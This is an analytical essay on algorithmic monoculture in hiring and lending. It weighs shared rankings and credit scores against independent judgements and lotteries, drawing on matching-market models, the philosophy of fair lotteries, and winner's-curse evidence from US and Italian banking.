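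A seed made from both the applicant and the firm gives each firm its own random number for each applicant. Applicants then get a new draw when they apply to another firm, but the same answer if they resubmit the same application to the same firm. If the software instead creates a new seed for every submission, applicants also get a new draw when they resubmit to the same firm, which rewards them for sending the same form repeatedly.

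| Seed made from | Passes at least once: ten firms, one submission each | Passes at least once: one firm, ten submissions |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant only | 20% | 20% |
| The applicant and the firm | 89% | 20% |
| A fresh number for each submission | 89% | 89% |

The middle scheme fits the proposal's aims best, but the firm would need to add the vacancy to the seed so that an applicant with an unlucky number doesn't keep it for all of the firm's future openings. The firm would also have to keep part of the recipe secret and check identities, or applicants could try new email addresses until one produced a favorable number. An auditor with the full recipe could rerun any decision.

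School admissions show how sharing one lottery across institutions can affect applicants. When a school's rules rank many students equally, a lottery breaks the ties. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes two common methods. Under single tie-breaking, one lottery ranks students for every school, while under multiple tie-breaking, each school has its own lottery. Chile uses multiple tie-breaking. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) used students' submitted lists of schools to simulate a switch to single tie-breaking there. In the simulation, the switch made students' results depend more on the lottery and widened the gap between those with lucky and unlucky numbers.

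Separate draws leave fewer students without a place, but they also give fewer students one of their top choices, according to several earlier studies that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues review. One of these studies found that separate draws help students who list many schools and hurt those who list few. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that if every student lists every school, the same number get a place under separate draws as under a single shared draw. The comparison with hiring is imperfect because school lotteries only break ties, while a weighted hiring lottery would let weaker candidates beat stronger ones.

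### Do weaker candidates deserve a chance?

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires lotteries in hiring. Job candidates are not equally qualified, so they don't have equal claims. Broome thinks that even someone with a slightly weaker claim should have a chance, but Hedden and Raghavan say he offers no argument for this beyond finding it plausible. They think fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim.

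Piller reports another argument that Broome made in 1984. If lotteries were fair only when claims were exactly equal, the slightest difference between two people's claims would outweigh the fairness of a lottery. Broome considers fairness too important to be outweighed so easily. Piller finds this convincing but admits that it won't persuade opponents, who deny that a lottery between slightly unequal claims is fair at all.

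Piller also reads Broome as favouring lotteries only when claims are close. If two people's claims would give them chances of 51% and 49%, choosing the first outright takes away a large chance from someone with almost as good a claim. If the chances would be 90% and 10%, choosing the first takes away very little, while a win for the second would be seriously unfair. Piller gives the example of two colleagues who finish a task early, so that one can go home. If one did nine times as much of the work, a lottery that let the other go home would seem wrong. On this reading, Broome's theory supports a partial lottery near the cutoff better than a lottery among all applicants.

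Hedden and Raghavan have another objection that applies even if Broome is right. Suppose that two candidates' fair chances are 90% and 10%. Always hiring the stronger one gives them chances of 100% and 0%, which are each 10 percentage points off. Tossing a coin gives them 50% each, which is 40 points off. Giving everyone an intermediate chance can therefore be less fair than giving some people no chance. This is a good objection to the claim that polyculture is fairer just because it spreads chances, but it is weaker against a weighted lottery, in which the firm sets the chances deliberately and can aim for 90 and 10. The comparison also reverses when candidates are close. If their fair chances are 55% and 45%, always hiring the stronger one is 45 points off, while a coin toss is only 5 points off.

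A firm can give applicants the right chances only if it can measure their claims. The philosophers James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that measuring claims is almost impossible, and that a lottery with the wrong weights is itself unfair. Jain and colleagues answer that every way of allocating scarce goods has this problem. A firm that ranks its applicants also has to estimate who is best and may be wrong.

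This uncertainty is the best reply to Hedden and Raghavan. A firm can't reliably give the job to the person with the strongest claim if it doesn't know who that is. In one US census dataset used to predict whether people have high or low incomes, 95% of people have exactly the same recorded features as someone in the other income group. A model that uses only those features can't tell them apart. Jain and colleagues conclude that a lottery may sacrifice less accuracy than it seems to.

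If a single firm's best estimates for two candidates are 0.51 and 0.49, choosing the first gives it slightly better odds, so uncertainty alone is no reason to draw lots. But the firm loses very little by drawing lots, and the case for doing so grows with the number of firms that use the same estimates. If they all choose the first candidate and the model has ranked the two in the wrong order, every firm makes the same mistake. If each firm drew lots separately, the second candidate would have a good chance of getting through somewhere. Someone whom the model wrongly scores at 0.01 would need 69 applications for an even chance of getting through once, and would gain much more from a firm that judged the application differently.

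## The case that a fixed number of jobs makes second chances zero-sum

In their reply to the critics of monoculture, Hedden and Raghavan assume that the number of jobs is fixed and that firms fill all of them. The number of people left jobless is then the same whether firms share one ranking of applicants or use many different ones, and the choice of ranking affects only who those people are.

### Three candidates and two firms

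After one firm hires someone, the next firm chooses from a smaller pool. It can therefore hire an applicant the first firm refused, despite the worry that shared software will lead both firms to refuse the same people. In an example from Hedden and Raghavan, candidates A, B and C apply to two firms with one job each. Firm 1 chooses first, and each firm hires its favourite among the remaining candidates, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's earlier model. If both firms rank A first, B second and C third, Firm 1 hires A and turns B down. Firm 2 then hires B, although nobody's score has changed.

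Hedden and Raghavan compare the two systems by counting every possible ranking. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and C comes last in two of them. If all six are equally likely, C has a one in three chance of ending up jobless under a shared ranking. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is jobless in the six pairs where Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its six rankings) and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three of its six), and in the six where Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 ranks A above C. That makes 12 pairs out of 36, so C's chance of being jobless is again one in three.

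On average, a second application is worth the same too. If Firm 1 refuses C, C has an even chance at Firm 2 under either system. But under a shared ranking, the runner-up is certain to get the second job and the last-placed candidate is certain to miss it, whereas with separate rankings both have an even chance.

The runner-up effect helps few people when applicants far outnumber jobs. Suppose that 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, one at each of 100 firms. Each hire moves everyone ranked lower up one place, so the last firm hires the person who started in 100th place. If the bookkeeper's garbled CV put him 800th, 700 people are still ahead of him when the last firm chooses.

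### Many candidates and a common cutoff

Peng and Garg reach the same conclusion about numbers in a large market where applicants also choose between firms. Their model has more applicants than places, and every firm has the same number of places. A firm sees an applicant's true value *v* only as a noisy score, *v* + *X*. The random error *X* is the same at all *m* firms under monoculture and drawn separately at each firm under polyculture. Applicants rank the firms, and every order is equally likely.

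The model assumes that the market ends in a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they ended up with. One way to reach such a matching is through rounds of applications, starting with all applicants applying to their favourite firm. Each firm provisionally keeps the highest scorers it has room for and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. A firm can drop someone it was keeping if a higher scorer applies. The process stops when everyone without a place has run out of firms to try.

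In a stable matching, each firm has a cutoff score, and applicants go to their favourite firm among those whose cutoffs they clear. The cutoffs settle at the level that exactly fills the places. Since no firm in the model is larger or more popular than another, they all have the same cutoff, *P*. An applicant gets a job somewhere if

*v* + *X* > *P*(mono) under monoculture, or

*v* + max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₘ) > *P*(poly) under polyculture.

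The cutoff has to be higher under polyculture, because an applicant's best score out of many is usually higher than a single score. Peng and Garg illustrate this with 1,000 applicants and 25 firms that have a total of 500 places. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors between −0.5 and 0.5. The cutoff is then 0.5 under monoculture and about 0.96 under polyculture, so applicants under polyculture get 25 separate judgements instead of one, but each is much harder to pass.

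Peng and Garg present this as a challenge to Creel and Hellman, who they think implicitly assume that a common algorithm must exclude more people from every opportunity. But in Peng and Garg's model an opportunity is a place at a firm, whereas Creel also counts having a human consider the application. The number of people whom every firm screens out can rise or fall even if the number without a job stays the same.

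If the number of jobless people is constant, what matters is who they are and how everyone else fares. Peng and Garg find that polyculture tends to select better applicants if very large errors are rare enough, but that people who get jobs fare better under monoculture.

### Why everyone hired gets their first choice

In Peng and Garg's model, every applicant hired under monoculture gets a job at their favourite firm. All firms see the same score and have the same cutoff, so anyone who clears it at one firm clears it at all of them and can choose freely. Their favourite firm has room for them because preferences are spread evenly and each firm is the first choice of exactly as many successful applicants as it has places.

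Under polyculture, an applicant might clear the cutoff at only two of the 25 firms, neither of them a favourite. In the market with 500 places, all 500 successful applicants get their first choice under monoculture, compared with about 145 under polyculture.

Not every applicant is better off with the shared score, however. Someone with a true value of 0.9 has a 90% chance of getting their first choice under monoculture and a 10% chance of getting nothing. Under polyculture, the same person is almost certain to get a job but has only a 44% chance of getting their first choice. Peng and Garg say that such applicants might prefer either system, depending on how much risk they will accept. A person with a true value of 0.3 is better off under monoculture, with a 30% chance of a job compared with none under polyculture.

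Hedden and Raghavan suggest that an applicant with offers from every firm could also bargain for higher pay, since replacing them may be costly. They add that most recent research on competing offers concerns people who already have a job, so it is unclear how much bargaining power an unemployed person would gain.

The first-choice result cannot hold exactly if most applicants want to work at the same firm, because that firm would run out of places. Peng and Garg simulated markets in which some firms were more popular than others, and applicants still tended to get firms they preferred under monoculture. They also trained simple models to predict whether people in Texas had high incomes and used the predictions to rank 13,593 people for 5,000 places at five imaginary firms. In all 50 comparisons, successful applicants got firms they ranked higher, on average, when the firms shared a model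 than when each used a different one. This supports the result about preferences but does not test how real employers hire.

### Whether a shared ranking shuts out whole groups

Even if monoculture doesn't change the number of jobless people, it would be worse if it concentrated joblessness in one race or gender. Hedden and Raghavan consider a tempting argument that it does. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. A shared algorithm leaves a whole group jobless if it ranks every member of the group in the bottom ten. With 90 different algorithms, it seems that all 90 would have to rank the whole group that low, which is far less likely.

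People can end up jobless under polyculture even if no algorithm ranks them near the bottom. A candidate could come second in all 90 rankings and still get nothing, if each firm had a different first choice and hired that person. Polyculture lowers the chance of coming last in every ranking, but it adds many other ways to miss out, and these make up for the difference. If we know nothing about the algorithms and treat every ranking as equally likely, any particular group of ten has the same chance of being the ten left jobless under both systems, about 1 in 17 trillion.

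The answer changes under other assumptions. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while using a mixture might give someone from every group a job. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that none of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others.

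Their test is whether a group loses every job, which almost never happens to a large group. The share of jobs the group gets is a more useful measure. *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (Kumar and Vishnoi, 2025) studies this share in a model with two institutions that both undervalue the same group. The model multiplies that group's scores by a number below 1 and varies how closely the institutions' evaluations agree. The group's share of places falls as the evaluations become less correlated, and even a modest loss of correlation can reduce it sharply.

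A simplified version shows why. Suppose that two equally popular firms have 500 places in all, and that 500 people from each of two groups apply to both. True scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each group, but both firms multiply Group 2's scores by 0.8. At any cutoff below 0.8, each firm is then 1.25 times as likely to refuse someone from Group 2 as someone from Group 1. If the firms share their scores, Group 2 applicants are also 1.25 times as likely to end up jobless. If the scores are independent, applicants end up jobless only if both firms refuse them, so the ratio rises to 1.25 squared, or about 1.56, which means the extra chance helps the favoured group more.

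*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* shows that groups can fare differently even when no firm is biased against any of them. In its model, this can happen when one group's scores are more closely correlated across evaluators than another's. Correlations could differ in this way if the data that firms share are more informative about some populations than others.

Suppose the same two firms did not have the bias. Both give a Group 2 member the same score, but they judge each Group 1 member independently. To fill 500 places, each firm must make offers to 38.2% of each group, so an audit of either firm would find equal offer rates. But only Group 1 members have an independent second chance at the other firm after one refuses them.

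| Two groups of 500 applicants, 500 places | Hired from Group 1 | Hired from Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms undervalue Group 2, shared scores | 278 | 222 |
| Both firms undervalue Group 2, independent scores | 305 | 195 |
| No bias, but only Group 2's scores are shared | 309 | 191 |

Second chances are zero-sum between the groups here. If Group 1's scores were shared too, the cutoff would fall and each group would get 250 jobs. An applicant does best when their own scores are independent and everyone else's are correlated, because the correlation among the others keeps the cutoff low.

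Whether separate judgements help a disadvantaged group therefore depends mostly on where the bias comes from. If it comes from a flaw in one vendor's model, members of the group can avoid it by applying to employers that use other vendors. If all the vendors' models learned the same bias from similar data, using separate models may make the group's position worse.

### The same people jobless year after year

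Another version of the objection is that, although each round of hiring leaves the same number of people jobless, under monoculture they are the same people every time. Hedden and Raghavan test this by supposing that jobs last a year and that everyone then reapplies to every firm.

If rankings never change, the objection has some force. A shared ranking then leaves the same people jobless every year. With separate rankings, who goes without a job can also depend on which firm hires first. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 goes first, it hires A, Firm 2 hires C, and B gets no job. If Firm 2 goes first, it hires A, Firm 1 hires B, and C gets no job.

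Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would not keep the same ranking forever, because people gain credentials and their work gets better or worse. Under monoculture, any change in who is at the bottom changes who is jobless, whereas under polyculture the same person can stay jobless even when the bottom of every firm's ranking changes. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires C. The next year, both rankings reverse and the firms hire C and A, which leaves B jobless again.

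They also note a tension in the case for polyculture. If many independent judgements together identify the best workers more reliably, the same workers may be chosen more consistently from year to year, which could mean more long-term unemployment for everyone else.

This is a fair warning against assuming that different algorithms produce turnover. But Hedden and Raghavan expect algorithms to track recent job performance, among other things, and someone without a job has none to show. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that longer unemployment lowers a person's chance of future interviews. An algorithm with up-to-date records could therefore make an early refusal harder to recover from. The same could happen under polyculture if every firm's algorithm marks people down for time out of work. So the objection depends on how many algorithms there are and how strongly one year's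 result affects the next.

Total harm also depends on how long each person is unemployed. Suppose half of a population is jobless each year for five years. If it is always the same half, 50% of people are jobless for all five years and the rest never are. If the half is chosen at random each year, only about 3% are jobless for all five. The average person spends two and a half years without work in both cases, but if the fifth year in a row does more damage than the first, total harm is greater when the same people are always jobless.

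Bommasani and colleagues give reasons to expect such damage. Long unemployment can use up people's savings and harm their physical and mental health, and repeated refusals can make them stop looking for work. Second chances could therefore reduce the total harm without creating any jobs. This argument favours a fresh lottery at each firm more clearly than a collection of fixed algorithms, because new draws are certain to vary somewhat from year to year.

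### Passing a threshold and filling a job

The fixed-jobs argument does not apply to a screen that passes everyone above a set score, as the pymetrics models did. On average, they recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants, or about 1,400 people for a position with an average number of applications.

But if an employer has ten vacancies, it will hire at most ten of the 1,400. Letting more people through makes the next stage more competitive. It also changes who can compete, which matters a great deal to anyone the software had wrongly screened out. Bommasani and colleagues did not observe final hiring decisions, so their data cannot show how often a recommendation led to a job.

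Hedden and Raghavan see no reason, without evidence, to expect much lower unemployment under polyculture. That is reasonable for most jobs that attract hundreds of applicants, but less convincing where workers are scarce. If a hospital needs forty nurses and will hire every qualified nurse who applies, a post stays empty when its software wrongly refuses one. Another hospital with different software may hire her, and nobody else loses a job. Peng and Garg's model leaves out such cases because it has more applicants than places, and its firms would always rather hire someone than no one. Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to lending, reasoning that creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend, but the argument applies less to a lender with money to spare.

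### When firms chase the same people

Even with plenty of applicants, jobs can stay empty if firms all pursue the same few. Hedden and Raghavan mention this as a "small caveat", but it is the main subject of *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025). In the paper's model, all firms see the same scores and choose at the same time whom to interview. Each firm can interview only a limited number of people and makes an offer to everyone who passes. Applicants with several offers accept one at random, and the firms they turn down don't get another try.

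In one of their examples, two firms can each interview a fifth of the applicants. Each applicant's score is their chance of passing an interview, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 1,000 applicants, each firm has 200 interviews. If both firms interview the top 200, who have an average score of 0.9, and always agree about who passes, they hire about 180 people between them. If they divide the top 400 instead, the average score falls to 0.8, but they hire about 320 people with the same total of 400 interviews.

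Neither firm would want to abandon this division. A firm has at least a 60% chance of hiring someone in the top 400 whom the other firm isn't interviewing, but at most a 50% chance of hiring someone both firms interview, because applicants with two offers choose between them at random. Firms acting in their own interest can therefore spread their interviews across more applicants, even when they all use the same algorithm. The gain grows with the number of firms and is largest when each can interview only a small share of the applicants.

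But a firm needs to know whom its competitors are interviewing. Baek and colleagues calculate how many interviews it would take to learn this by trial and error. Suppose that 10% of interviews lead to a hire in one group of applicants and 15% in another. To have a 90% chance of identifying the better group, a firm would need to interview 162 people from each. Few firms could interview that many, and the better group might change as other firms adjusted. Baek and colleagues therefore suggest that hiring platforms tell firms how many others are interviewing each applicant. They expect that without this information, most firms will keep pursuing the top scorers.

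Baek and colleagues' model probably exaggerates the problem, because a real firm can go back to its list if its first choice declines. Peng and Garg's stable matching model simplifies in the opposite direction by assuming that firms can keep going back until every place is full. Baek and colleagues think that real hiring falls somewhere between the two. The closer it is to their model, the more jobs a shared ranking will leave empty, at least for a while. Their model also treats all successful hires as equally valuable, which they consider a good approximation for entry-level jobs with many openings but perhaps not for a chief executive.

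### The same interviews spread over more people

One person can have ten interviews but usually takes only one job, so when firms share a ranking, interviews go repeatedly to the same people in a way that jobs cannot. The next table shows how many of 1,000 applicants get at least one interview if each firm interviews 100 people. The independent rankings are random relative to one another, and in the last column no two firms interview the same person.

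| Firms | Interviews in total | People interviewed: shared ranking | People interviewed: independent rankings | People interviewed: no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 190 | 200 |
| 5 | 500 | 100 | 410 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 651 | 1,000 |

When ten firms rank applicants independently, more than six times as many people get interviews as when the firms share one ranking, and no firm has to conduct more interviews. The people at the top of the shared ranking lose most of their interviews, but a tenth interview adds much less to their chance of getting an offer than a first. If each interview independently has a 30% chance of leading to an offer, ten interviews give a person a 97% chance of at least one offer.

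At that success rate, the ten firms make about 300 offers under either system. These offers go to about 97 people with a shared ranking and about 263 with independent rankings. The difference would be smaller if people lower in the shared ranking were less likely to pass an interview.

The number of jobs determines whether the additional 166 people gain at anyone's expense. If the ten firms have 90 jobs in total, both systems produce enough candidates to fill them, and anyone hired because interviews are spread more widely takes a job from someone else. If the firms have 200 jobs, the shared ranking leaves more than 100 of them empty after the first round. Independent rankings could fill most or all of those empty jobs without taking work from anyone.

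## The lenders' case against independent second opinions

The fixed-jobs argument is weak where lenders can approve everyone who meets their standard, but lenders have a different objection to second chances. Each additional bank gives people who are unlikely to repay another chance to be approved by luck, and a bank that lends to someone who doesn't repay loses money.

### More banks, weaker borrowers

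In *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, Broecker (1990) modelled a market in which each bank runs an imperfect test of whether an applicant will repay. The tests are independent, and each bank announces the interest rate at which it will lend to people who pass. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test and the average borrower becomes less likely to repay. Most good risks can get a loan even when there are only a few banks, so the extra approvals go mainly to bad risks.

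Suppose 1,000 people want a loan, and half are good risks and half are bad. Each bank's test passes a good risk 90% of the time and a bad risk 30% of the time. Everyone tries one bank after another until one approves them or there are none left. With *n* banks, the chance of getting a loan is 1 − 0.1ⁿ for a good risk and 1 − 0.7ⁿ for a bad one. The last column assumes that a loan to a good risk earns the bank £100 and a loan to a bad risk costs it £200.

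| Banks | Good risks with a loan | Bad risks with a loan | Bad risks as a share of borrowers | Banks' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 150 | 25% | £15,000 |
| 2 | 495 | 255 | 34% | −£1,500 |
| 3 | 500 | 329 | 40% | about −£16,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 486 | 49% | about −£47,000 |

The tests are as accurate in the last row as in the first, but with ten banks they screen out hardly anyone, so the borrowers are almost the same mixture as the applicants.

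The damage comes from the later applications. The first bank refuses 50 good risks and 350 bad ones. When these 400 people try a second bank, it approves 45 of the good risks and 105 of the bad, so 70% of its loans to them are mistakes. Each round of refusals divides the ratio of good to bad risks among those still looking for a loan by seven, so 94% of the third bank's approvals from this group are bad. A bank that knew about the earlier refusals could turn these people away, but in this example the banks can't tell them from first-time applicants. Because of this effect, known as the winner's curse, an applicant who passes a bank's test after failing two others is almost certainly a bad risk, even though one who passes the first test is probably a good one.

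Banks can respond by changing their interest rates. Broecker shows that if all of them charge the same rate, each has a reason to undercut the rest. In the market with two banks, suppose everyone applies to both and takes the cheaper offer. At equal rates, 34% of each bank's borrowers are bad risks. If one bank charges slightly less, it gets everyone who passes its test, and its share of bad risks falls to 25%. The other bank then lends only to people the cheaper one refused, and 70% of its borrowers are bad risks. That bank would have to charge much more, tighten its test or stop lending, and a tighter test would also turn away more good risks.

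A single bank wrongly refuses 50 good risks, and second opinions from two more banks get almost all of them a loan. But the two extra banks also approve nearly 180 more bad risks, so fewer than a quarter of the additional loans go to good risks.

### Loan losses where there are more banks

*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) looked for this effect in American banks' accounts. If the theory is right, new banks should suffer most, because they also attract a backlog of people whom every existing bank in town has already refused.

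Shaffer compared the share of loans that banks of different ages wrote off because they no longer expected repayment, using about 475,000 quarterly observations covering all US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995. New banks wrote off unusually little in their first year. Their rate was about double that of established banks in years three to six, and still 37% to 56% higher in years seven to nine. Inexperience could also explain the higher rates, though Shaffer points out that regulators require a new bank to have experienced people in key positions. A new bank might also lower its standards to win customers, which would produce much the same write-off figures.

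Shaffer's second test compared the 1990 losses of nearly 3,000 banks that were more than five years old and each operated in a single metropolitan area. Banks with more local rivals had higher write-off rates. An increase from five banks to six was associated with a rise of 0.027 percentage points in the write-off rate, and an increase from nine to ten with a rise of 0.016, against an average rate of about 1%. The increases shrink as banks are added, as one would expect if most people give up after a few refusals. The areas in the sample had between 4 and 311 banks, and Shaffer estimated that the write-off rate differed by about 0.65 percentage points between those extremes.

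This fits the winner's curse but doesn't establish it. Shaffer had no records of individual applicants, and stiffer competition could lead banks to take more risks even if nobody applied twice. The number of banks and the other local characteristics Shaffer included explain less than 2% of the variation in losses.

Higher losses for banks also don't necessarily make a place poorer. Household incomes grew faster between 1979 and 1989 in metropolitan areas with more banks. Shaffer can't say why, but suggests that some of the extra lending may have helped. When a risky business succeeds, the bank earns only its interest, while the owner and the town may gain much more. If they do, some loans that look like mistakes to the bank are worth making.

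### Borrowers who keep looking

*Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent study that follows borrowers rather than banks. It covers 1.3 million US mortgages from 2001 to 2011 and 3.3 million mortgage applications from 2001 to 2013. The researchers counted how many times lenders had checked each person's credit report in the 45 days before the final application. US credit bureaus don't show lenders a person's other recent applications, so that people can shop around. This meant the researchers could see searches that the lenders could not.

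Borrowers whose credit reports showed five checks were about 49% more likely to default in a given year than those with one, even when they had similar credit scores, debts and incomes. Lenders were also more likely to refuse people who had searched more. The winner's curse predicts both results, because people who have been refused many times have failed tests that the next lender knows nothing about.

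Searching more didn't reliably bring a cheaper loan either. Average interest rates fell as the number of credit checks went from one to three, then rose with further checks. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who search for a bargain from people who search because lenders keep refusing them. To test this, they looked separately at borrowers whom lenders hardly ever refuse. In that group, those who searched more did pay less.

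They used these patterns to estimate a model with two types of borrower. About 27% are strong risks, who pass practically every lender's check. The other 73% are weak risks, who pass 19% of the time, so a weak borrower who applies to five lenders has a 66% chance of being approved by at least one. On these estimates, nearly every refusal is correct, and second opinions mostly give lenders more chances to approve weak borrowers by mistake.

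That conclusion depends heavily on the model. It sorts everyone into two types and assumes that each new lender judges independently, so it can't show how often real lenders repeat one another's mistakes. The data don't follow people from a refusal to their next lender, and some of the credit checks are for people who turned down an offer. The weak type is also a broad category. Its estimated default rate of 2.9% a year is costly for a lender, but the great majority of these borrowers keep paying in any one year.

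The possibility of refusal hurts borrowers even when they eventually find a loan. Someone with a 50% chance of approval needs two applications on average to get one approval, and so behaves as if each search cost twice as much. In general, if *p* is the chance of approval and *c* is the cost of a search, the effective cost is *c*/*p*. People with a low *p* therefore accept expensive offers that others would decline, and lenders who know this can charge them higher rates. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a market in which half the lenders refused members of one group twice as often as the other half did. The group's average mortgage rate rose by 0.29 percentage points. Its members paid more even at lenders that did not discriminate, so access to a fair second lender did not fully protect them.

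*Searching for Approval* (Agarwal, Grigsby and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, suggested that better screening with AI and big data could make weak borrowers even more likely to end up with expensive loans. Its reasoning was that people who expect more accurate screening to get them refused elsewhere are more willing to accept any loan they are offered.

### One score for every bank

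The winner's curse arises only when banks' tests disagree. If all banks rely on what Shaffer calls a common filter, meaning the same data and the same criteria, an applicant who fails at one bank fails at all of them, and adding banks does not worsen the pool. For lenders, algorithmic monoculture is therefore a remedy for the winner's curse. Commercial credit scores come close to a common filter. The best known in the United States is the FICO score, which uses credit bureau records to rate how likely a person is to repay.

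Sharing one test among banks works even when the test is poor. In one of Shaffer's examples, 20 banks each run an independent test that classifies 90% of applicants correctly. A bad credit risk who applies to all 20 has an 88% chance of passing at least one test. A single shared test would produce the same rate of loan losses if it were right only 53% of the time.

However, two systems with equal loss rates can differ greatly in who gets credit. Of the same 500 good and 500 bad risks, the 20 independent tests approve all of the good and about 439 of the bad, while the shared test approves about 266 good and 234 bad. Bad risks make up 47% of borrowers in both cases, but the shared test leaves 234 good risks with no loan and nowhere else to try.

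Profits depend on the numbers of both kinds of loan, so Shaffer also calculated when banks would earn the same from either system. In one example, 80% of applicants are good risks, bad risks repay half of what they owe, and the interest rate is 10%. The shared test then needs to be right only 53.5% of the time to be as profitable as the independent ones. If 90% of applicants are good risks and bad risks repay 80%, it has to be right 89.7% of the time, almost as often as the tests it replaces. Shaffer concludes that banks should be keener on shared scores in a recession, when more borrowers default. Wrongly refused borrowers may also need another lender most during a recession.

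The pattern across types of loan gives the idea some support. In Shaffer's comparison of metropolitan areas, those with more banks had higher losses on commercial loans but no clear difference in losses on consumer loans, for which lenders commonly use the same credit bureau data. The pattern may have other causes, though. For example, credit card lenders compete nationally, so the number of banks in a city is a poor guide to how many card lenders its residents can try.

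A reliable borrower's credit file might wrongly include a stranger's missed payments. If three independent lenders with other sources of information each had a 90% chance of recognizing her as a good risk, the chance that all three would refuse her would be 1 in 1,000. If all three use the faulty file and the same cutoff, they will all refuse her. Sharing the file and cutoff may still leave the lenders better off overall, because it also keeps out many people who would not have repaid. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much weight her exclusion should have against the losses the lenders avoid, which can't be determined from their accounts.

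She may still get a loan if the lenders set different cutoffs. Shaffer expects that borrowers would then learn which banks accept lower scores, and that those banks would charge more to cover their losses. A higher interest rate is better for her than being refused, but she would be paying for the risk of the stranger whose debts are in her file by mistake.

### Letting banks see earlier refusals

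Banks could also keep their separate tests and tell each other the results. Italy does something like this. When a firm asks a new bank for a loan, the bank can consult a register at the country's central bank. The register shows how many other banks have enquired about the firm in the past six months without lending to it. It doesn't name those banks or give their reasons.

In *Sharing information on lending decisions*, Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene (2014) used this register to study about 3.3 million applications that Italian firms made to banks new to them between 2003 and 2012. Banks approved 21% of them. The researchers expected a visible refusal to affect the next bank's decision in two opposite ways. The bank learns that another lender saw a problem. But applying takes time and money, so a firm that keeps applying after a refusal may be showing that it has good reason to expect success.

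In a simple comparison, each earlier refusal was associated with a 0.7 percentage point lower chance of approval, and the drop was much larger for the smallest tenth of firms. But weak firms collect more refusals, so this doesn't show that banks were reacting to the register. The researchers therefore compared applications that the same firm made in the same quarter. In that comparison, each refusal was associated with a 1.3-point higher chance of approval for most firms, but a chance about 1 point lower for the smallest.

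Albertazzi and colleagues take the increase as a sign that persistent firms convince banks of their quality. But a firm that gets its loan has little reason to keep applying, so its approval tends to come after its refusals. That order alone could produce a positive figure, even if no bank ever looked at the register. It cannot explain the negative figure for the smallest firms, so that result is more convincing.

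As a further check, the researchers looked at refusals from eight or nine months earlier, which the six-month limit hid from the banks. For the smallest firms, each visible refusal was associated with a chance of approval about 1.2 percentage points lower, while the hidden ones made almost no difference. Banks seem to have relied on their competitors' judgement mainly when they had little other information, as with a tiny firm that has few published accounts.

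Each further refusal also made a firm more likely to end its search without a loan, and the smallest firms were the most easily discouraged. The register could not have helped banks without making the search harder for some applicants, and the data do not show how many of the firms that gave up would have repaid.

The study's main finding changed before publication. The journal version, *Information externalities in the credit market and the spell of credit rationing* (Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene, 2017), reports that past refusals reduce the chance of approval and make firms more likely to stop looking. Its summary no longer features the benefit to the average firm. Both versions find that refusals discourage further applications, so that result is the safest to rely on.

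Employers have no such register, but they can see from a CV how long an applicant has been out of work. Albertazzi and colleagues compare the Italian banks with the employers in a 1991 model by the economist Lockwood. Those employers test every applicant themselves and also treat long unemployment as a possible sign that other employers have tested and rejected the person.

### Should an application leave a trace?

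In Britain, a lender's check can leave a mark on the applicant's credit report, and later lenders may read several recent marks as a sign that earlier applications failed. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, worried that this discourages people from shopping around. In 2016 it recommended "soft" searches, which let a lender look at a credit history without leaving a mark.

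*Information disclosure and information acquisition in credit markets* (Siciliani and Eccles, 2024) compares the two arrangements in a model with two lenders. Either lender can pay for an advanced screening system, perhaps one that uses AI. Borrowers don't know whether they are safe or risky, but they know which lender has the better system.

Suppose only one of two lenders has an advanced screening system, and applications are visible. Anyone the advanced lender refuses then looks risky to the traditional lender and gets no loan, so borrowers will apply to the advanced lender only if it offers a lower rate. Say borrowers would pay at most 20% interest, the traditional lender charges 14% and accepts everyone who applies there first, and the advanced lender approves 80% of applicants. Going to the traditional lender saves a borrower 6 percentage points for certain. To match this, the advanced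 lender has to offer 12.5%, which saves 7.5 points with a probability of 80%. Approved borrowers gain from the discount, but the rest lose their second chance, including any safe borrowers the system has misjudged.

With soft searches, the traditional lender can't tell whom the advanced lender has already turned down, so it lends to some of them. It charges higher rates to protect itself against this winner's curse, which lets the advanced lender charge more too. Siciliani and Eccles find that hidden applications therefore make better screening more profitable. Visible applications lower the rates that borrowers see but weaken the incentive to invest in screening, especially for a new lender that pays more for its own funds. In their model, such a lender buys the advanced system only if applications are hidden.

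So keeping refusals private gives borrowers another chance, but it may also encourage lenders to build the systems they use to refuse them. However, Siciliani and Eccles assume that if both lenders bought advanced screening, they would make the same decision about every borrower, perhaps because they would use the same outside suppliers of data or algorithms. In that case, hiding the first refusal would not help the borrower, since the second lender would also refuse the loan.

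## Whether real employers refuse the same people

Siciliani and Eccles assume that two lenders with advanced screening would agree about every borrower, while Broecker assumes that banks make mistakes independently. Real employers could fall anywhere between these two cases. Outsiders can rarely tell where, because each employer sees only its own decisions.

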